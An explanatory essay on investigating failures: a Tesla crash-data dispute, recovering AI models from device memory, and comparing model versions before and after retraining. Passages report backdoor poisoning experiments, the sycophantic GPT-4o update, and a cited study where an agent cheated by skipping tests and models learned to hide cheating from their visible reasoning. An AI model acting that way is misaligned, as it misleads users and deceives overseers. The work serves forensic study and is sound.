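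After Tesla's server confirmed receipt of the data, the car "unlinked" its own copy. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post, cites court testimony that this was standard practice. Unlinking a file removes the entry that the computer uses to find it, but the contents usually stay in storage until new data overwrites them. The data was therefore probably still in the car, but only Tesla had a copy that was easy to use.

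About two months later David Riso, an investigator for the Florida Highway Patrol, took two parts of the car to a Tesla service centre: the media unit, which includes the central screen, and the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. A technician connected the media unit to another Tesla, copied some data and told Riso it was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time of the visit.

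Powering it on put the data at risk. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that doing so starts automatic processes, sometimes including software updates, that use the same storage as the snapshot. These could have erased the unlinked data that afternoon without anyone deciding to delete it.

### How outsiders recovered the snapshot

The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. The company told the court that it had searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. But the files were still on the servers. Searching an index can miss stored files if the index has no matching entry for them.

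In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both units from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They also consulted a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had long experience extracting data from damaged Teslas. According to greentheonly, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer and updating it to see what happened. The hacker objected that someone who wanted to destroy the evidence would recommend exactly that.

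After long negotiations, the two sides inspected the units together on 30 October. The hacker Greentheonly then searched a forensic copy of the computer's storage so that the original could not be altered. Within minutes, Greentheonly found the snapshot data, marked for deletion, and proof that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data since the litigation began.

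Greentheonly used the data to make an augmented video, which the jury later watched. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. The plaintiffs also had log data that Tesla had handed over late. The plaintiffs said this data showed the radar detecting the parked car from more than 350 feet, which would have left almost four seconds for a warning or braking.

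### The dispute over intent, and the verdict

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data. They said the company had indexed the snapshot correctly and somebody had later tried to delete it from the servers. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that Tesla had the snapshot all along, unless the deletion was incomplete. This is a guess, but somebody might have removed the index entry and left the files in place, which would also explain the failed search.

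Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but argued that it had no reason to hide data that showed McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs had asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial. She found insufficient evidence of intent and let the case go to trial, but ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data.

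In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame. The award consisted of $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), the company argued, among other things, that the jury should not have heard the evidence about its handling of the data. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

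The case then went to a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief there on 9 July 2026, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. They asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would bring the punitive award below $130 million. The court appears not to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

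### A hole in one account and a bias in the other

The audio from flight 1282 existed only in the recorder, so it was lost when the recorder overwrote it. One copy of the Tesla data was on servers that only Tesla could search, and the other was in police storage, where nobody had the skill to read it. The plaintiffs learned what was on the servers only because the police copy survived. Greentheonly doubts that anyone could read such a copy today, because Tesla has tightened access to the data in its cars.

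The airliner and the car both deleted data automatically, regardless of what it showed, so the deletion in the car is not evidence of a cover-up. But Tesla chose a design that leaves the company with the only convenient copy after a crash. Automatic deletion would not explain the loss of the server copy if somebody deleted it by hand, and the evidence that somebody did is the manager's testimony about what probably happened.

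The missing cockpit audio mostly left a gap in the evidence. The NTSB knew exactly which period it had lost, had other recorders that covered the flight, and could leave the interphone question open. The loss may also have introduced a slight bias, because nobody could check what the crew remembered saying against a recording.

The gap in the Tesla evidence was less neutral. Without the snapshot, there was still plenty of evidence against McGee, who admitted looking away from the road, but much less about what Autopilot had detected. The plaintiffs also had to prove that the product was defective, so missing evidence hurt their case even if Tesla lost it by accident. Jurors who had seen the video assigned Tesla a third of the blame, though Smith's point that the video also counts against McGee is fair.

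Once the snapshot was found, the way the data had gone missing probably began to hurt Tesla. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data likely had a "significant impact on the verdict". If so, part of the award reflects how Tesla handled the evidence after the crash, which has no bearing on whether Autopilot was defective.

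## Recovering a model from the memory of a running machine

The data from the Tesla crash survived five years in police custody because it was in storage that keeps its contents without power. A computer's working memory, which holds the programs and data in use, loses its contents soon after the power goes off. An AI model usually survives this because its weights are also saved in a file. But some models keep learning after deployment, and their newest weights may exist only in the working memory of one device. Switching off that device would then destroy the version that failed, and the factory copy has different weights.

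*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for recovering models that change on the device where they run. The tool extracts the model from a memory image, which is a copy of everything in working memory at one moment. One example is Apple's Face ID, which, according to the paper, retrains on pictures of the user when the user enters the right PIN. Tesla's cars are another, but that example is less clear, because if a manufacturer trains one model centrally and sends it to every car, it still has a copy of what each car was running.

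How much a shutdown destroys depends on how often the device saves its weights. A product that never saved them would lose what it had learned at every restart, so real products presumably save them from time to time and lose only the changes since the last save. The saved file may be encrypted and therefore useless to an investigator, but weights in working memory are normally unencrypted because the model has to use them.

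### How AI Psychiatry rebuilds a model

The parts of a model are scattered through a memory image, which has no index to show where they are. The GPU's memory holds the weights as numbers, with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. The computer's main memory holds the names and sizes of the layers and the addresses of their weights. AI Psychiatry uses this information to work out which numbers on the GPU belong to which layer.

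1. **Copy the memory.** One program copies all of main memory. A debugging feature of the GPU software then stops the model's process and copies its GPU memory.
2. **Find the model.** The tool locates the running Python program in the image, and then Python's garbage collector, which keeps track of objects so that it can free memory. It searches those objects for one that has the structure of a neural network.
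3. **Match the structure to the weights.** For each layer, the tool looks for an array of numbers with the right name, shape and length, and follows its address to the numbers themselves.
4. **Rebuild the model.** The old addresses mean nothing on another computer, so the tool creates an empty model with the same layers in a live process and copies the numbers into it.
5. **Test it.** The investigator can now run the model on any input and inspect its weights.

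Artefacts complicate the third step. Arrays that a program has released can remain in memory, like the unlinked data in the Tesla. In one image, the tool found 849 arrays that had the right shape and length but were corrupt or already released. An examiner who used one of these could build a model that never ran.

### Thirty recovered models

Oygenblik and colleagues tested the tool on 30 models trained to recognise American traffic signs (the LISA dataset), sort small pictures into ten categories (CIFAR-10) or tell positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB). The tool recovered every layer and every weight of each model, which they call 100% accuracy. The rebuilt models got the same test scores as the originals, whether those scores were high (98.5%) or mediocre (64.1%).

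The 30 models cover only five network designs, each built in three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks for building such models. The largest had 94.6 million weights. Recovery took at most 11 minutes in PyTorch but up to six hours in TensorFlow, where the links between a model and its weights are harder to follow.

### The backdoor tests

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a wrong answer whenever its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. Oygenblik and colleagues imagined a self-driving car that passes its safety tests, keeps learning on the road, then misreads a sign and crashes. To simulate an attacker who had slowly corrupted the car's training data, they trained two network designs on new images, 6%, 10% or 16% of which contained one of four kinds of trigger. This gave 24 poisoned models, and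 they trained eight more on clean images only.

They then compared two methods of looking for the backdoor. AEVA only sends inputs to the model and reads the answers, so it doesn't need access to the weights. Neural Cleanse needs a model whose weights the investigator can access, such as one rebuilt by AI Psychiatry. For each type of sign, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify every input as that sign. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor.

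Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in all 24 poisoned models and flagged none of the eight clean ones. (The paper's text counts 32 correct detections, but its detailed results list only 24 poisoned models.) In four of the poisoned models, it also wrongly flagged a second type of sign. AEVA found no backdoor in any of the poisoned models and took 41 to 58 hours per model, compared with about an hour and a half for Neural Cleanse. The comparison shows that an investigator without the weights could miss a backdoor, but with only one method of each kind, it doesn't establish that testing from the outside must fail.

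Finding a backdoor does not prove that it caused the crash. The triggers worked up to 99.6% of the time in some of these models but only 1.3% of the time in another, so the backdoor in that model would be a poor explanation for any particular accident. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that the investigator also look for the trigger on signs near the scene. Finding it there would make the case much stronger.

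A negative result is harder to use, because a model without a backdoor can still misread a sign if it learned badly, and a search for backdoors would not reveal that. The Conversation's *Forensics Tool ‘Reanimates’ the ‘Brains’ of AIs That Fail* (2025), an article by two of AI Psychiatry's developers, goes too far in claiming that if the tool finds no vulnerability, investigators can rule out the AI and look at other causes, such as a faulty camera.

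### Recovering the code as well

AI Psychiatry, the starting point in 2024, recovers a model's weights but not the code that specifies how to combine them. This gap is important because the weights are of little use without that code. The framework supplies the code for standard layers, but many companies write their own layers. In February 2026, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues presented a tool in *Achieving Zen* that recovers the code for custom layers as well as the weights.

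Python translates a program into a compact form called bytecode, which stays in memory while the program runs. Zen collects the bytecode and keeps the parts that refer to the model's layers. It then compares the weights, structure and code with a library of well-known open models, on the assumption that most private models are adaptations of public ones. Once Zen has found the closest match, the investigator downloads that model, and Zen patches it with the code that differs.

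In one example, the investigator had a drone with a customised object-recognition model. The drone's memory contained 59,054 functions, of which Zen attributed 342 to the model. The closest match was YOLOv5, a public object detector, and the patch consisted of nine new classes of code, eight new functions and three changed ones. The patched model performed exactly as well as the original. The researchers then used its internals to design slightly altered images, which fooled it 82.3% of the time.

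Zen identified and ran all 21 models in the study, seven public and 14 customised. Exporting the recovered weights to ONNX, a standard file format, produced a working model for only one of the 14, because the format needs definitions of any custom layers. The library contained the right relative for every model, so the study didn't test how Zen would perform on a model with no public ancestor.

### Large models and ordinary machines

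The largest model in the Zen study was Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, about 85 times as many as the largest in the earlier study. The evidence for its recovery is weaker, because Oygenblik and colleagues checked by hand whether the Llama models' output on 100 text samples was reasonable, and a slightly damaged model might pass that test. They also describe taking images of main memory only, so the study doesn't extend the GPU result to language models.

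Neither study covers a model spread over several accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do a model's arithmetic. Large language models need to be spread out in this way. In the benchmarks of *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion weights ran on one GPU, but the 70-billion version needed two and the 405-billion version eight. At two bytes per weight, the 405-billion version takes up about 810 gigabytes. An investigator would have to copy the memory of all eight GPUs and work out how the pieces fit together. This may well be possible, but nobody appears to have published a test of it.

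Both studies also copied memory from a healthy machine while the model's process was alive. A crash that cuts the power would leave nothing to copy. Even if the machine keeps running, the investigator may be unable to copy the GPU memory by the method AI Psychiatry requires. The researchers triggered the copy by writing to a channel that the GPU software opens when the process starts. According to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, this feature is off by default, so somebody has to switch it on before the failure. Some devices also keep models in protected areas of memory that block copying.

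### Weights, activations and caches

AI Psychiatry recovered models from a GPU's memory. Two years later, Dehghantanha and Homayoun called the recovery of accelerator memory "largely aspirational". Both can be true because they concern different contents of that memory.

Weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the model is loaded. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates from a particular input, and later calculations can overwrite them within the same request. The key-value (KV) cache holds intermediate results for each token of a conversation, so that a language model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. Dehghantanha and Homayoun are referring to activations and the cache, and they rank weights separately, among the more stable kinds of evidence. That ranking suits a model with fixed weights, but on a device that keeps learning, the newest weights can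 be lost at shutdown along with everything else in memory.

A rebuilt model lets an investigator test how the system responds to a given input. To learn what the system was processing when it failed, the investigator needs the input itself or the traces it left. AI Psychiatry can extract the block of memory that holds the model's input, which its developers suggest as a way to learn the input's format. But a car's camera supplies a stream of images, so a copy of that memory made a minute after a crash would probably contain a later image.

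Language models may also leave behind a KV cache. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), each entry in this cache corresponds to one token of the user's input, and some services move the cache out of the GPU into other memory or storage. The paper describes three attacks that aim to reconstruct the input from the cache and the model's weights. An investigator with both could presumably try the same.

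The text of a prompt can also survive in main memory. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, planted a unique code in the prompts of 12 successive users of a language model on a local server, then searched the server's memory. They found 110 copies of prompts, from 11 of the 12 users. The software had copied each prompt several times and released the memory without erasing it. After the researchers patched it to clear some of these copies, 78 remained, still from 11 users. While the process is running, an investigator may therefore be able to recover part of a context window that was never logged, though a busier server would probably overwrite it sooner. An investigator who copies a server's memory will also collect the conversations of people unconnected with the incident.

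### Examining the wrong version

For a model that learns on the device, the main distortion is the loss of its latest weights when the machine powers off. An investigator can make this worse by testing the factory copy instead. That copy is the wrong model because it lacks what the model learned on the device, even though it is still available, runs, and has a hash that matches the manufacturer's records, confirming that it is unaltered.

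An experiment by Oygenblik and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They took ten memory images of each of two models, five minutes apart, while the models kept learning. They poisoned 10% of the training data after the fourth image and went back to clean data after the eighth. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Images | Training data | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | How often the trigger worked |
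|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Clean | 95.4–95.7% | About 1% or less |
| 5 to 8 | 10% poisoned | 95.3–95.8% | 97.9% |
| 9 and 10 | Clean | 95.1% | 97.4% |

Five minutes of poisoned training were enough to install the backdoor. An investigator would have recovered a sound model from the fourth image but a compromised one from the fifth. The difference in their accuracy (95.5% and 95.3%) was well within the normal variation, so an ordinary performance test would not have shown that the fourth image was out of date.

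The backdoor survived ten minutes of clean training, so taking the memory image slightly too late would have done less harm here. The experiment ended after those ten minutes, and weeks of further learning might weaken or remove a fault. A device that stays on after an incident may therefore alter the evidence, much as the cockpit recorder on flight 1282 did by continuing to run.

A factory copy of the model may lack a fault that the device learned later, or have one that later learning corrected. Investigators could tell the versions apart by comparing hashes, but a model that keeps learning gets a new hash with every update, so the device would have to record the new hash each time.

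## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and the comparison of models before and after retraining

Developers of most large language models train new versions centrally, move all users to them and, if a version turns out badly, move users back. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered people excessively. Stored weights don't decay, so the two versions could still be compared after the withdrawal, but only by OpenAI, which alone had the files. One of the main research tools for such comparisons was also found to show many differences that did not exist.

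### The update and the rollback

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout of an updated version began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

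ChatGPT users therefore talked to at least three different systems within a few days. A reply saved on Saturday came from the new weights under the old instructions. A reply saved on Monday could have come from the new weights under the new instructions, or from the old weights if the rollback had already reached that user. A screenshot that shows only the date isn't enough to tell which. Somebody who tested ChatGPT on Monday morning might also have concluded that the fault was mild, when the faulty weights were still running and the new instructions were reducing their effect.

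### Changes that may have combined badly

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, was more detailed. In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

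Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company thought the new signal, based on user feedback, had probably increased the shift towards flattery, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory feature make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

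An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can do this. Suppose the main signal discourages flattery with a strength of 5, and each of three changes encourages it with a strength of 2. One or two changes add up to only 2 or 4, but all three add up to 6, which is enough to outweigh the main signal. An investigator who tests each change separately on the old model will find all of them harmless. If the investigator instead starts from the faulty model, removing any one change will make the fault disappear, so they could easily blame the first one they remove.

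The only complete test is to train a version for every combination of changes. Three changes require $2^3 = 8$ versions, and each further change doubles the number. Testing the three changes one at a time covers four of the eight versions (the old model and one version for each change).

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model looked good before launch, but none of the evaluations that could influence a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal came from. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the result was weak evidence that the model was good.

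### Who could test which version

OpenAI must have kept the earlier version, since it later restored that version. It presumably kept the withdrawn one as well, though neither account confirms this. If so, it could give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers. It could also use its training records to retrain the model without one or more of the changes. Neither account reports such an experiment, so the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis. Ezell and colleagues cite the update as an incident whose cause was not obvious even to the developer.

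Outside researchers had much less to work with. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API can request a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Another option, chatgpt-4o-latest, gave them whatever version ChatGPT was using. In March 2025 OpenAI announced plans to bring its recent improvements to a dated version. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not done so by August 2026, and that the newest dated version was still the one from November 2024. Outsiders therefore never had a fixed copy of the faulty version or of the version that OpenAI restored. They had the conversations that users saved during those few days, which were probably the most absurd ones.

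In early December 2026, GPT-4o is only partly available. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users objected. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates its retirement from ChatGPT to 13 February 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the removal of chatgpt-4o-latest from the API to four days later, and gives 23 October as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 version. The August and November 2024 versions will remain in the API until 14 January 2027, as OpenAI told developers in October. Both are older than the faulty update, so tests on them can't show what it did.

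Even while GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT, tests of it there could be misleading, because another model might have written some of the replies. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. A test of whether GPT-4o still encouraged people's worst impulses would have involved such topics.

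A dated version may not be stable either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as an evaluator. The paper's "coupling" measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight runs of the same test in June. The paper calls a silent update to the model the only plausible explanation. The evidence does not justify that conclusion, because a statistical difference between results does not establish its cause. Eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the test or in the system that served the model.

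### Comparing weights, activations and features

For someone with access to both versions, the simplest comparison is to give them the same prompts. This reveals only the faults that someone thought to test for, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Comparing the models' internals, which researchers call model diffing, might reveal a change that nobody was looking for.

The obvious first step is to subtract one version's weights from the other's, which gives billions of small, unlabelled numbers. Fine-tuning, or further training of a model that already works, tends to change the weights very little, so the size of the difference is a poor guide to what the model now does differently.

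A model's activations on a given text are easier to interpret. The examiner runs the same text through both versions and subtracts:

$$\delta = h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer of the model and one position in the text. An examiner can also break the activations down into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. A feature might be active when the user asks for something harmful or states something false.

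A crosscoder is a tool that finds features in two models at once and sorts them into those that both models share and those that only one has. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It is itself a small neural network, and it learns to rebuild the activations of both models from a single list of features. Leaving out a constant term, it approximates them as

$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

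The base model is the model before training for conversation, and the chat model is the model after it. The value $f_j(x)$ measures how active feature $j$ is on the text $x$, and it is the same for both models. The vectors $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ are what the feature adds to each model's activations. If the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the feature adds almost nothing to the base model's activations, and the natural conclusion is that chat training created it.

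### How a shared feature comes to look new

That conclusion is often wrong, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed. The trouble comes from how the original crosscoder learns. A description that uses a few features at a time is easier to read, so the training penalises the crosscoder by the amount

$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

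where the double bars mean length. This penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose, in a simplified case, that one feature is always active at strength 1. Its true contribution to a model is $a$, and the crosscoder sets the length $d$ to minimise the squared error plus a penalty, $(a-d)^2 + \mu d$. The best length is $a - \mu/2$, or zero if that is negative. If $\mu$ is 0.3 and the feature contributes 1 to the chat model and 0.1 to the base model, the crosscoder gives it a length of 0.85 in the chat model. The penalty reduces its length in the base model to zero, even though the feature is present there at a tenth of the strength.

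The second problem, which Minder and colleagues call decoupling, occurs even when a feature is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent it correctly, as one shared feature, or as two separate features, one with a length of zero in the base model and the other with a length of zero in the chat model. Both representations reconstruct the activations equally well, and the penalty is the same because the lengths add up to the same total. Training therefore doesn't favour the correct representation, and one feature may seem to have vanished and another to have appeared when nothing changed.

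### How many features the tool misclassified

To find the false reports, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly new feature and looked for it directly in the base model's activations. They calculated the multiple of the feature that best fits those activations,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2,$$

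did the same for the chat model, and divided the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. They counted a feature as falsely new if the ratio was above 0.6.

They also tested a crosscoder with a different training rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features (about 100 per piece of text in the main experiment) and sets the rest to zero. Because this rule has no penalty on length, it removes the pressure that causes shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two half-features take up two places among the active features, while one shared feature needs only one.

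| Models compared | Original: "new" features | Of these, false | BatchTopK: "new" features | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before and after chat training | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after chat training | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, before and after chat training | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
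| Gemma 2 2B chat model, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The main experiment used a small open model from Google. Even by a lenient test, about two thirds of the features that the original crosscoder labelled as new were not new, so its count was about three times too high. This is probably AI research's closest parallel to the inflated digoxin reading in the de Berk case, where the immunoassays also counted other molecules as digoxin.

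The last two rows are the most worrying for an investigator. Chat training changes a model a great deal, but the medical and reasoning models had been through a smaller update, of the kind that might precede an incident. When an update makes few real changes, nearly all the listed changes are false.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels were related to behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features ranked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap over the first few words of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. With all the features, however, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap. The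 original crosscoder had captured the difference between the models just as well, but had labelled the wrong features as "new".

Some of the features that BatchTopK found clearly affect behaviour. One was active on harmful requests, and when the researchers strengthened it artificially, the chat model declined to explain how to make cheese at home, citing the need for safety precautions. (It then gave some general information anyway.)

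The corrected method has the opposite bias, towards shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so it takes priority over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. The method can therefore miss a genuinely new feature. The researchers tried a version without this bias, but it brought back decoupling and found no more genuinely new features. For the medical model, BatchTopK labelled no features as new, although 13 had ratios below 0.2, which suggests that the training did add something.

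The experiments also covered only small models and one middle layer of each. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about chat behaviour as the part they captured. Neither crosscoder can distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. That distinction would be crucial for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's account implies that the tendency to flatter was already there and the update released it. If so, searching for a new "flattery feature" would be misdirected.

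### Traces of narrow training

Training can also leave a real mark that is easy to overinterpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have some odd property. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as bad rules for baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six played a game in which they kept a word secret. The last had picked up a preference for cats by training only on lists of numbers that another model had produced. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights.

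The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model before and after it was fine-tuned. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens and interpreted it using two methods. The first translates the difference into words. For the cat-loving model, the top ten results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The second adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the activations while the model writes, which pushes the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning. With the difference added, the cake model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something like a recipe.

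They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. Agents that could only chat with the models managed 39% at best, even with 50 questions. For details of the training, the agent with the results got a high mark for 30% of the models, against 1% for the others.

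Comparing a model with an older version could be very useful after an incident, especially if the immediately preceding version is missing. In one experiment, researchers compared each of ten fine-tuned models with a much older version from before any chat training. The agent did about equally well, although the differences now also included all the effects of chat training.

The explanation seems to be overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the training material too closely. If every training document is about cakes, for example, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations along the direction of the trace with those of the original model. The fine-tuned models then got worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as one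 would expect if the trace came from overfitting. The third got slightly worse, but it also did worse after unrelated changes of the same kind.

Mixing ordinary text into the training largely removes the trace. The researchers held the number of documents about a false fact at 40,000 and added different amounts of web text. As few as 4,000 web samples weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average, and with 80,000, the enlarged difference hardly pushed the text towards the subject.

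### Does a strong trace mean a strong effect?

A strong trace does not reliably mean a strong effect on behaviour. The two are somewhat connected, since removing the trace made the models worse at their training material, and training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the false belief. In one of the three models in the mixing experiment, a small Llama, the belief also weakened noticeably as the trace disappeared. In the other two, the belief weakened much less and largely remained after most of the trace was gone.

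Chat training changes behaviour about as much as any fine-tuning does, turning a program that continues text into one that answers questions and refuses some requests. Yet *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found little or no trace of it with this method, which makes chat training an even clearer counterexample. The strength of a trace seems to depend mostly on how uniform the training material was.

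An investigator who finds a strong trace of some narrow training should therefore treat it as a lead about what the training covered, and test separately whether it affected the behaviour in question. Finding no trace is even weaker evidence. The GPT-4o update drew on feedback from a huge number of conversations on all kinds of subjects, so this method might well have found nothing, even if investigators had both sets of weights. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

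### Retraining that hides a fault

After a failure, a developer often retrains the model to correct the fault, and anyone who examines the model later sees only the retrained version. If the fault no longer appears, the retraining may have removed it or may have taught the model not to show it.

One experiment of this kind concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. It can be good evidence. For example, when one of OpenAI's agents cheated on a programming task by skipping the tests of its code, its reasoning showed the plan. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues which found that strongly penalising models whenever their reasoning mentions cheating can lead them to hide the bad behaviour. An examiner who read the reasoning afterwards would find no mention of cheating and might take that as a sign of recovery.

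The study shows that training against the visible sign of a fault can remove the sign without fixing the fault. It does not show how often this happens, and training that targets the behaviour itself may work better. There is reason to expect the problem elsewhere, because several studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens, weakens or redirects abilities that a model already has, though Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. If fine-tuning does work this way, a corrected model will often still contain whatever produced the fault. The road-sign experiment is a small example, in which a backdoor survived ten minutes of clean training and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs did not reveal it.

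A rollback avoids this problem. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored had never been through the faulty training, so no behaviour from that training could remain hidden in it. OpenAI also planned to refine its training to steer later models away from sycophancy, and the problem could arise in those models.

Decoupling can make a feature seem to vanish as easily as it can make one seem new. In the Gemma experiment, the original crosscoder listed 1,437 features as unique to the base model, while BatchTopK listed five. The researchers concentrated on the "new" features and did not check the base-only ones in the same way, but the drop suggests that most of the 1,437 were still present after training. An examiner who used the original crosscoder to compare a faulty model with its corrected successor might therefore find the feature behind the fault listed as base-only and wrongly report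 that training had removed it.

### Telling a change in the model from an error in the tool

Two kinds of experiment can separate the effects of retraining from errors in the measuring tool. One keeps the weights fixed and changes the tool. The two crosscoders compared the same pair of Gemma models, so the fall from 3,176 new features to 134 has to come from the tools. The other, which is simpler, would compare a model with an exact copy of itself, so that any difference the tool reported would be an error.

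The examiner can also keep the tool fixed and change the training. When the researchers added ordinary text to the cake documents, the trace faded even though they read it the same way, so the trace was a real product of the training. It was still a misleading guide to behaviour, because a correct measurement of a real change can mislead an examiner who mistakes it for a measurement of something else.

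The first kind of experiment needs the weights of both versions, and the second also needs the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training. For the GPT-4o update, only OpenAI could do either. An outsider with API access to a current version can compare its answers with old transcripts, but any difference could come from the weights, the system prompt, the serving system or which transcripts people chose to save.

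## Faults that change when they are replayed: Claude in 2025

In August 2025 some users of Claude complained that its answers had got worse. At first Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and it began investigating only late in the month. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, attributes the problems to three faults in the serving system and none in the models. An investigator who had saved the weights and run them on a healthy server would presumably have got normal answers.

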